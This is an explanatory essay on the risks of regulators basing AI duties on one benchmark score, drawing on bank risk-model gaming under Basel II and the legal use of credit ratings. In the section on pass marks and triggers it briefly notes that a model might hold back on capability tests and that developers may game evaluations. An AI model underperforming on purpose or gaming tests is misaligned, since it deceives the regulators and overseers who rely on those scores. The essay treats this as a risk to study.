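# Risks of regulators relying on a single standardized AI evaluation score

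## What it means for a rule to depend on one score

To limit the risks of artificial intelligence, regulators want to put heavier duties on a model that could help someone build a weapon than on one that summarises emails, and they may want to keep a model off the market until it behaves acceptably. One way to sort models is to test them. Under a *single-score rule*, a developer's legal duties depend on one score. If the model's score falls on one side of a line, the developer must notify an authority, add safeguards or delay a release, and otherwise it has no such duty.

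Bank supervisors and financial lawmakers have tied duties to numbers of this kind for decades, using banks' own risk estimates and private agencies' credit ratings. The method has failed often enough to be worth studying before anyone copies it into AI law. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it legally required.

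### From a test to a legal duty

An *evaluation* is any structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some are quizzes. Others are human uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much an AI system helps people attempting a difficult or dangerous task. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them. In LiveCodeBench, a typical benchmark, the model writes programs to solve a set of programming problems, a computer runs the programs against test cases, and the score is the percentage of problems solved.

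That percentage depends on the set-up as well as the model. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes an extreme case. OpenAI's Astra model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, when it ran in the benchmark makers' own test software. It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's software, which improved the model's memory. If a law had set a threshold of 80%, the same model would have been above it in one set-up and below it in the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, publishes its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, so that outsiders can audit how it arrives at a score.

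To make a rule out of a score, a regulator sets a *cut-off*, the value at which the legal consequence changes. The score then serves as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what the regulator cares about. For example, a government may care about a model's score on programming puzzles because it worries that a model good at them can also break into computer systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, treating performance on proxy tasks as evidence of whether a model is nearing a level of capability that makes severe harm possible. The paper favors results that show gradual improvement over a bare pass or fail. A cut-off ignores gradual differences. If it is set at 50%, the same duties apply to a model scoring 49% as to one scoring 10%, while different duties apply to one scoring 51%.

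Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the relation between score and reality as an equation:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the observed score and q is the quality that nobody can observe directly, such as true capability or safety. Systematic bias, ξ, can arise when test questions leak into a model's training data. Random noise is ε, and B is the benchmark's validity, roughly how well its questions still distinguish the leading models. If B halves, the variance of the noise quadruples. A regulator who attaches a duty to s wants to govern q, but a developer can change s by changing ξ alone.

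### Pass marks and triggers

Developers push scores up or down depending on what they are used for. They want to score above a safety pass mark, which they must reach before they may release a model, and below a capability trigger, at which extra duties begin.

Company policies contain both pass marks and triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces two pass marks from xAI's risk management framework (2025). xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and its dishonesty rate stayed below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The coding company Magic set a trigger. If one of its models exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system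 of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If those evaluations are not ready when a model exceeds that score, Magic has committed to halt development until they are.

Someone checking compliance with a pass mark therefore has to look for signs that the developer trained the model to do well on the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. With a trigger, they have to look for signs that the developer tested half-heartedly, with poor instructions or too few tools, or that the model held back. The coding benchmark Magic chose has some protection against this, because developers advertise coding scores to customers, and a company that advertises 80% cannot easily report 45% to its regulator. Tests of dangerous biology knowledge lack this protection because developers don't advertise those scores.

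Both companies also rely on proxies that track risk only loosely. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that "MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", meaning the risk that an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. The objection is reasonable, because a model can be truthful in MASK's short exchanges and still act dangerously when it works on its own for days. Magic's proxy is outdated. Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June that a model it ranked among the strongest of its size scored 87.7% on the sixth version of LiveCodeBench, so a 50% threshold no longer identifies models at the frontier of coding.

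### Opening an inquiry or settling the matter

Magic's trigger starts testing rather than deciding whether a model is dangerous. xAI's MASK threshold came closer to deciding that, since a model that failed it could not be deployed. This difference matters more than exactly where the threshold is set, because a wrong score that only prompts more testing wastes some time and money, but one that settles whether a model can be deployed can let a dangerous model through or keep a harmless one off the market.

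Several developers use simple preliminary checks to decide which models to examine more closely. In the policies that METR collected, Microsoft runs what it calls a leading indicator assessment at least every six months and examines any model with frontier capabilities more deeply. Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. One of its officers could also order an assessment at their own discretion.

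A rule that uses one score to select models for further investigation also exempts the rest. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, explicitly presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have placed definitively below that threshold. This presumption saves effort and will usually be right. But the errors to worry about with this type of rule are scores that are too low, whether by accident or design, because models with those scores are not investigated further.

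### The case for a single number

The best argument for a rule based on a single score is that anyone can check whether a company met it, for example whether a score of 52% is above a 50% threshold. Companies' own safety policies are harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. An outsider cannot predict what a company will do under such a policy, or show afterwards that the company violated it.

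A developer facing a numerical rule can work out its duties before it spends money on a product, and a court can decide a dispute without forming its own view of AI risk. That certainty is worth more as penalties rise. Running the same test in the same way also makes two companies' models comparable, which the companies' own descriptions never do. An automated benchmark needs a computer and some hours, while an uplift trial needs recruits, supervisors and weeks, so a small agency can run few such trials. A newcomer and a large company face the same threshold. Companies will lobby over where to set it, but they do so once and in view of their rivals, instead of privately over every model. The regulator must also follow the threshold, so it cannot quietly overlook a breach by a politically favoured firm.

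xAI's later practice illustrates what a switch to judgement costs. In the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June, test results help to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, but the final decision "also reflects an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". As a way of thinking about risk this is better than a dishonesty rate on MASK. It is also much harder for anyone outside xAI to contest.

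Members of the public made many of the same points in a consultation reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The consultation had 45 participants, ran alongside an expert survey and covered thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Twelve participants valued such thresholds because they are quantifiable and six because they are enforceable; smaller numbers called them simple, objective, externally verifiable or equitable. Test scores share these advantages only in part. An auditor can reconstruct training compute from hardware records, but a test score depends on how hard the tester tried, as the two results for Astra show.

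### Goodhart's law, gaming and common error

A measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. This observation, called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the standard warning against such rules.

Suppose that 100 models take a safety test before any law refers to it. Forty score 70 or more, and 2 of those (5%) later cause a serious incident. Sixty score below 70, and 18 of those (30%) cause one. The regulator therefore makes 70 the pass mark. The next year, 100 similar models take the test, but the developers of 20 of the weaker ones have trained them on questions like those in the test. This raises their scores above 70 and changes nothing else. Now 60 models pass, and at the old rates 2 + 6 = 8 of them (13%) cause a serious incident, more than double the earlier share, even though the pass mark is the same.

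This is *gaming*, which means changing the score without a matching change in what it stands for. In Esposito and Zhang's equation, the developers raised ξ but did not change q. Gaming need not involve fraud. An engineer who picks whichever of several training methods does best on the official test may game it without intending to.

The other danger is *common error*, a single mistake that affects many institutions because they all rely on the same measure. Suppose the official test for help with biological weapons leaves out an important step in making them. Every developer that uses the test will then underestimate how much its models can help. If each developer had used a different test, some of the tests would probably have caught the problem, and the conflicting results would have alerted the regulator. When every developer uses the same test, the results agree, and the regulator may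 mistake that agreement for confirmation. Auditors who search for cheating will not find this kind of mistake, because nobody cheated. Standardising makes scores comparable, but it can also make common error worse.

### Where scores already count

The most important legal example is Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk". Providers of such models have extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission must assess using appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate individual models,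 either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks without choosing one or setting a score. Its only number is a threshold for the compute used to train a model, which is a proxy for capability rather than an evaluation of it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and asks for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of capability and risk. The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, so a benchmark cut-off could enter EU law without a new statute.

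The Commission designates individual models using seven criteria in *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act: the model's number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes a high market impact once a developer has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. It gives the criteria no weights, so designation remains a matter of judgement. Combining a numerical threshold with individual designation is sensible, because the threshold quickly brings in most of the relevant models and officials can add those it misses.

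These provisions are binding law, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The threshold itself is outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Technical standards could one day give test results further legal force, since the law presumes that a developer who follows an official EU standard complies with the matching duties. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European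 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Magic's 50% threshold and xAI's 1 in 2 threshold began as voluntary commitments. If a developer covered by the law publishes a threshold like these, it may become enforceable, which gives developers a reason to publish vaguer ones.

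Other schemes go further towards a single score. A Chinese standard for generative AI services sets pass rates on a bank of test questions. Two other ideas have only been proposed so far. One is an index that would combine benchmark results into one capability score for the EU's classification. OpenAI's leaders have also suggested that companies cap AI capability using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

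### What experts favour

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take a survey, and 166 took part. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and authorities can enforce (1.46). A numerical threshold meets both criteria well. Support was weaker for requiring thresholds to be quantitative (0.62), and respondents agreed that Goodhart's law is a problem for thresholds (1.20).

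Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20), and that different thresholds should use different metrics (1.13). They also rejected a single threshold for training compute (−0.53), but that answer is weaker evidence against single-score rules, because the alternative offered was two or more levels of compute, which would still be one measure.

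When a model exceeds a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm, respondents strongly favoured further scrutiny before release (1.49). Their support for a strict rule against deploying such a model averaged 0.00, mainly because they distrusted current methods of estimating risk. They would still let a measurement they doubted trigger an investigation. Private-sector respondents were less willing to accept even that use. They leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer examination (−0.17), while respondents outside the private sector supported it (0.79).

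## How banks tuned their own risk models to lower their capital

The largest banks have often computed for themselves the number that regulators use to judge their *capital*. Capital is the money that belongs to a bank's shareholders, as opposed to money borrowed from depositors and others. Losses on bad loans come out of capital first, so a bank with little capital fails easily. The law sets a minimum because banks still prefer to hold little, since deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout shift part of the cost of failure to other people.

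### Capital and risk weights

Suppose a bank owns €200 million of government bonds, €400 million of home loans and €400 million of loans to companies. It has €60 million of capital and has borrowed the other €940 million. The Basel accords, which an international committee of central banks and supervisors has written since 1988, give each asset a *risk weight*, the percentage of its value that counts towards the bank's capital requirement. If regulators instead required capital equal to a fixed share of all assets, a government bond would require as much capital as a loan of the same size to a struggling builder.

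With weights of 0% for the bonds, 50% for the home loans and 100% for the company loans, the bank has 0 + 200 + 400 = €600 million of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio is 60/600, or 10%. If the minimum is 8%, the bank needs €48 million of capital and has €12 million to spare.

If the average weight on the company loans falls to 75%, risk-weighted assets drop to €500 million, the capital ratio rises to 12%, and the bank needs only €40 million of capital. It has not raised any capital or given up any risky borrowers, but it can now pay the excess out to shareholders or use it to support more lending.

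The first accord, Basel I, set five fixed risk weights (0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%) that banks could not change, and all ordinary company loans fell into the top category. Critics soon pointed out that this encouraged banks to take risks (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, 2021). A bank needed €8 of capital for a €100 loan, whether it lent to a solid manufacturer or a shaky builder. If the manufacturer's loan earned €1 a year after expected losses and the builder's earned €2, the bank's return on capital was 12.5% on the first and 25% on the second. A bank that wanted the best return therefore had reason to hold the riskiest assets in each category, and its capital ratio would look the same as a cautious competitor's.

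### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to end this. It let large banks replace the fixed weights with weights from their own statistical models, provided that a supervisor approved each *internal model*. Under this internal ratings approach, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year (PD), the share of the loan it would then lose (loss given default, or LGD), and how much the borrower will owe at that point. It also accounts for the loan's remaining term. In a simpler version, the bank estimates only the PD, and the regulator fixes the other values.

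A formula turns these inputs into capital per euro lent:

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R describes how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and m adjusts for the loan's length. The term beginning with N is the borrower's probability of default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula subtracts the ordinary default probability because the interest a bank charges should cover its ordinary losses. Basel II then multiplied the result by 1.06. Dividing that by the 8% minimum gives the risk weight.

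As an example, two banks assess the same unsecured loan to a large company, using the regulator's standard values of 45% for loss given default and two and a half years for the length of the loan. One bank estimates the company's default probability at 0.38%, and the other estimates it at 0.49%.

| Step | Estimate of 0.38% | Estimate of 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability in the very bad year | 8.3% | 9.7% |
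| Minus the ordinary default probability | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Times loss given default (45%) | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Times the adjustment for length (1.37 and 1.34) | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Times 1.06: capital required | 5.19% | 5.85% |
| Risk weight | 65% | 73% |

The lower estimate saves 66 cents of capital per €100 lent, or €66 million on €10 billion of such loans. It would also be very hard to prove wrong, because the two estimates imply 3.8 and 4.9 defaults a year among 1,000 companies like this one, and the annual count varies by more than that through chance alone. The curve is steepest for the safest borrowers, so cutting a low estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves far more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount. Many banks run more than 100 such models with thousands of parameters between them, and a supervisor has to check them all.

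### German loans under two sets of rules

Behn and colleagues tested whether banks took advantage of this, using the loan register of Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 adopted internal models. These were mostly the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Each bank submitted a plan of up to five years and switched one portfolio at a time, once the supervisor had approved the models for it. The bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years, and a shortage of examiners caused further delays. The switch was permanent and covered every loan in the portfolio, so a bank could not choose individual loans to switch.

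For several years, then, the same bank had some loans under internal models and others still under fixed weights. It estimated default probabilities for both, since it needed a record of estimates to win approval. But the estimates affected its capital only for the portfolios that had already moved. The two groups looked like this between 2008 and 2012:

| Averages for the 45 banks' loans | Estimate sets capital | Estimate does not set capital |
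|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight (for the second group, what the formula would have given) | 49% | 59% |
| Initial loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks' risk estimates were too optimistic by about 0.8 percentage points when they affected capital, and slightly too pessimistic when they did not. An earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The shortfall appeared in every year of the sample, through a recession and a recovery, so the financial crisis cannot fully explain it.

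To rule out the possibility that the two groups contained different kinds of company, the researchers looked at companies that had loans from two of these banks in the same year, where one bank had already moved its loan to the new approach and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as being in default on all of them. The estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's estimates for the same company. The loan worked through above uses the median estimate of 0.38%, and correcting a 22% shortfall raises it to 0.49%.

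Even when lending to the same company in the same year, banks charged higher interest rates on the loans for which they reported less risk. A bank that believed its low estimate would have had reason to charge less, so the rates suggest that the banks knew the risk and charged for it, but left it out of the estimates they reported to the supervisor. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly loan observations out of almost 300,000. A bank may also charge more because a borrower cannot get a loan elsewhere.

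Banks underestimated default risk most where a low estimate saved the most capital. In the safest quarter of loans under internal models, ranked by estimated risk, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the riskiest quarter, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. For the same company, estimates were also lower at banks with thinner capital and at banks that depended more on lending for their income. Bank size fit this pattern less well, since the larger banks among the 45 understated default risk less. If the banks had used actual default rates in the formula, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required.

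### How the estimates drifted

Banks did not have to falsify any numbers to do this. The errors came mainly from new loans. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, banks did not cut the estimates on its existing loans, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. By 2010, loans made in the year after the reform had defaulted more often than predicted, and the gap between actual and predicted default rates was about 1 percentage point wider than for loans made in the year before it. The researchers found no such difference for loans still under fixed weights.

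Behn and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Part of a default estimate rests on a loan officer's judgement, for example of the quality of a company's managers, and an officer whose bank gains from low estimates has little reason to record bad impressions. It could also happen unintentionally. Suppose five banks assess a company and their models err in different directions. The bank with the most optimistic model has the lowest capital requirement, so it offers the best terms and wins the loan. Its estimate then enters the register. The estimates for loans that banks actually make are therefore too low, even if the five models are right on average.

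The approved models were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers in roughly the right order, but their estimates of default risk were too low overall. A supervisor who tested only the ranking would have approved them, even though capital requirements depend on the level of the estimates.

The study's conclusions changed between versions. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) claimed to be the first to show that model-based regulation "actually increased the credit risk of financial institutions". Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), the published article, no longer makes that claim. In it, they say that banks "optimized" the rules and systematically underreported risk, and they examine how this affected the banks' ability to absorb shocks. In the 2021 version, they add that they do not allege outright fraud or judge whether the reform did more harm than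 good. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which may have helped some borrowers. The later framing fits the evidence better. The data show that banks held less capital against a given risk than the rules intended, but comparing two groups of loans during a transition cannot establish how risky the whole banking system would have been without the reform.

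### Different banks, same borrower

US data allow a similar test across banks. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one company under one contract, and US supervisors collect each bank's risk estimates for large syndicated loans. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports from 15 very large banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they took the median default estimate and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it.

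The differences between banks were systematic. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it, whereas random differences would roughly cancel out over hundreds of loans. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with default estimates 0.07 points lower. This link also held within each bank over time, so a permanently bolder attitude to risk is unlikely to explain it. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalised banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third. The weakly capitalised banks' low estimates also explained the interest rates they charged less well, which suggests that the banks may have left information out.

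The median estimate can itself be wrong, and Plosser and Santos acknowledge that they measure bias relative to other banks rather than accuracy. They also find the effect of weak capital strongest on riskier loans, whereas Behn and colleagues, studying German banks, find the worst underestimates on the safest. Both studies explain their pattern by the shape of the same curve. In the German study, banks reduce low estimates because each small cut saves a lot of capital, while in the American study they make bigger cuts to high estimates because small ones save too little. Since the same curve can explain opposite results, neither pattern proves much about motive by itself. The link with weak capital, which appears in both countries, is better evidence.

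Banks can disagree about risk for reasons other than gaming. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks and also found wide differences on the same loans, but only a few of the banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace such differences partly to banks' incentives, but also to their choice of models and private information about borrowers. For example, a bank that has handled a company's accounts for twenty years may have good grounds for a lower estimate of its risk.

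For *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, asked 32 major international banks to estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, most of all for governments, which seldom default and so leave little data. For a bank with a 10% capital ratio, the differences could move an outlier's reported ratio to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

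The Basel Committee's follow-up, *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), covered 35 banks' loans to households and small businesses, where defaults are common enough to check the estimates against. It found that estimated and actual default rates matched reasonably well on average. Individual banks' estimates differed much more from actual rates, partly because local conditions differ. Some banks had supported their estimates for one class of loan with data from an unrelated class. The good average offers little reassurance because the capital rule applies to each bank separately, and one bank's extra capital does not cover another's losses.

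### Trading losses

Risk models can be checked faster for trading than for loans, because loans take years to go bad and a bank can always blame the economy when they do. For their trading portfolios, banks report a *value at risk*, a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The higher this figure, the more capital the bank needs. If a bank reports it honestly, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter however risky the portfolio is, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher value at risk.

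Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of these figures from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Losses exceeded the reported figure 0.54 times a quarter on average, almost exactly as often as they should. But the rate was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards, so anyone who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the models worked.

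Extreme markets explain part of the jump. To separate that part from deliberate underreporting, the researchers compared banks with each other in the same quarter and each bank with its own past. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter, about three times the usual rate. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. When a bank was short of capital, its reported figures also responded less to recent market swings, which suggests that banks adjusted their assumptions about volatility.

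The penalty for bad estimates created its own incentive. Supervisors count the days in a year when a bank's losses exceed its reported figure. Up to four such days puts the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone with closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, and ten or more in a red zone. A bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the yellow zone's penalty and has less to lose from another. In the next quarter, banks just above the yellow-zone threshold had almost five times as many excess losses as banks just below it. A bank's model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth bad day and the fifth, so this is good evidence that incentives shaped the reported figures. It also shows how a penalty with a sharp cut-off can weaken discipline among those who have already crossed it.

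The delay between offence and penalty makes matters worse. A bank that understates its risk saves capital immediately but is penalized only some quarters later, if at all. Understating risk is especially tempting when a bank is desperate for capital, so the figures were least reliable when supervisors most needed them.

### The defence of internal models

When the Basel Committee proposed to stop banks from using internal models for several kinds of loan, the Institute of International Finance (2016), which lobbies for large banks, raised a serious objection. In a letter to the committee, it argued that the fixed categories replacing the models would overstate the risk of the best borrowers and understate that of the weakest. For large companies with a credit rating, the proposed risk weights were 20, 50, 100 and 150%, and every unrated company would get 100%. This brings back the problem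 of Basel I, in which a bank earns more on its capital by lending to the riskiest borrower in each category. Banks also use capital requirements to price loans and set staff pay, so a crude weight affects even the decisions of individual loan officers.

The letter adds that a lack of defaults, which makes some loans hard to model, is a sign that they are safe. Differences in risk weights between banks may also reflect real differences in risk. The Basel Committee's 2013 study, which also drew on data from more than 100 banks, supports this point, attributing most of the variation in average risk weights to what the banks owned. The magazine Euromoney reported that Dutch, Danish and Swedish banks gave their home loans average risk weights in the low teens, while the proposed standard weights ran from 25% to 100%. That gap could reflect very safe borrowers or models that greatly underestimate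 risk, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

However, real differences in risk cannot explain why, when two banks lend to the same company in the same year, the one whose capital is at stake reports 22% less risk. The defence of internal models is stronger as an argument against replacing them with fixed weights, which discard information about borrowers' relative risk. Internal models rank borrowers well, and the banks that used them expanded lending most to companies with low default estimates, as the reform intended.

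The Institute of International Finance proposed a compromise for loans to banks and insurers, in which banks would keep their internal models but use them only to sort borrowers into a larger number of fixed categories. This would use the banks' rankings of borrowers, which are fairly reliable, and let the regulator set the level of risk, which banks get wrong. A bank could still gain by changing an estimate enough to move a borrower into a safer category, but smaller reductions would no longer lower its capital. The Basel Committee ultimately kept internal models for many loans and limited how much they can reduce a bank's required capital, through an *output floor* tied to the standard method.

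### A stake in the score

In the German data, the same 45 banks estimated default risk for both groups of loans. Their estimates were sound, even a little cautious, when capital did not depend on them, but unreliable when it did. A regulator can therefore learn a good deal from a company's internal numbers, as long as it does not reward the company for reporting good ones.

These studies offer much less evidence about a standardized score, which an outsider computes in the same way for everyone. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would have done better, since banks would adapt to those too, but no bank in their data used such a model. Some findings hint that an outside measure restrains banks. Banks underreported risk less for German companies with a credit rating from an agency, though these were only 0.1% of the sample. In the American data, banks with weak capital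 distorted their estimates less for publicly traded companies, about which anyone can find information.

Basel I is the closest thing in this history to a standardized score, and banks could choose riskier loans without tampering with its weights. Standardizing a score prevents a company from picking a favourable model, which was the main opportunity under Basel II, but the company can still change what it submits for scoring. Standardizing also invites errors that every company shares. The Basel Committee could see that something was wrong because 32 banks gave different estimates for the same borrowers, and a single shared model would have removed that disagreement.

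## What happened when credit ratings were written into law

A credit rating is a private agency's grade of how likely a bond's borrower is to repay it. AAA is the top grade, bonds rated BBB- or higher count as *investment grade*, and anything lower is speculative, or junk. Ratings resemble a standardized AI score more closely than the estimates from banks' internal models do, because a rating comes from an outsider and is the same for everyone who holds the bond. US regulators began to rely on ratings in the 1930s and have been trying to stop since 2010.

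### From rating manuals to law

John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and investors bought the ratings in printed manuals. Regulators began using the ratings after the crash of 1929. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) describes how an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York combined the ratings of all a bank's bonds into a single number, the bank's "desirability weighting". In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid. The banks had to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds.

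In 1936 the Comptroller's office banned banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. This ruled out more than 1,000 of about 2,000 listed bonds. Bankers protested that ratings only described past performance and would lull banks into a false sense of security. The Comptroller replied that each bank's directors remained responsible for its investments, and that he did not intend to delegate that responsibility to the rating agencies. But the rule gave the agencies great power. They had previously rated bonds after companies issued them, but now a company that wanted to sell bonds to banks needed a rating first.

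In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the method to securities firms with a rule that set how much capital they needed, partly according to the ratings of the bonds they held. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), an archival history of the rule, found that the first draft did not mention ratings. The idea came from firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already used them. The history also documents that some SEC staff preferred market prices. They had good reason to be wary of ratings, because they had recently investigated the collapse of the Penn Central railway, whose short-term debt had kept a "prime" rating until three weeks before its bankruptcy.

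The final rule required ratings from at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". In 1976 the SEC gave this status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Without it, as the economist Lawrence White explained in an article for the Cato Institute, a bogus agency could have sold AAA ratings to anyone willing to pay. But the status also protected the three agencies from competition. Of about 150 rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, only ten had it. SEC staff did not propose reviewing the rule even after concluding in 1977 that Moody's and S&P had failed to look properly into New York City's finances before the city's fiscal crisis.

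International bank regulation followed in 2004, when Basel II converted ratings directly into risk weights for banks without internal models. The tables below come from the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. A securitisation is a security that pays investors out of a pool of loans.

| Rating | Risk weight for a company loan | Risk weight for a securitisation |
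|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A- | 50% | 50% |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 100% | 100% |
| BB+ to BB- | 100% | 350% |
| B+ and below | 150% | Bank deducts the full amount from its capital |
| Unrated | 100% | The same, with some exceptions |

At the 8% minimum, a bank needed €8 million of capital for €100 million of a securitisation rated BBB-, and €28 million if the rating was one notch lower. A weak company could also lower its bank's capital requirement by having no rating.

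### Selling permission

Partnoy wanted to explain why rating agencies prospered in periods when their ratings were poor guides to risk. Without regulation, he argues, an agency depends on its reputation, because investors stop paying for ratings that mislead them. Once a rule refers to its ratings, the agency also sells what he calls a *regulatory license*, which is the permission or cost saving that comes with a good rating. His example is a company that certifies meat. As long as shoppers can ignore its seal, the company would lose customers by approving bad meat. If the government then allows people to buy only meat with a seal from an approved certifier, shoppers need the seal even if they no longer trust it, so the company can approve meat full of fat and filler as long as it keeps the government's approval.

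Between 1968 and 1970 the agencies also moved to an *issuer-pays* arrangement, in which the borrower pays for the rating of its own bond. The fees paid for many more analysts. Moody's had never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935, but by 1995 it had 560 analysts and S&P had 800. The arrangement also encouraged *rating shopping*, in which a borrower sounds out several agencies and hires the most generous one.

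Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris modelled how regulation affects a rating agency's choices in their 2013 paper *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. As a simplified example, suppose an agency rates 100 bonds, of which 50 are sound, and it costs $2 to examine each one. A believable AAA saves a sound borrower $10 in interest. Any AAA, believable or not, also saves $4 because the bond's buyers face lower capital requirements. The agency can charge borrowers the full saving.

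If the agency examines every bond and gives 50 of them AAA, it earns 50 × $14 − $200 = $500. If it gives all 100 AAA without examining them, investors learn nothing from the grade and the agency earns less, 100 × $4 = $400. But if the regulatory saving rises from $4 to $8, the agency earns $700 by examining the bonds and $800 by giving them all AAA without examining them. In the full model, a small regulatory advantage can make ratings more or less informative, while a large enough one makes gathering information unprofitable.

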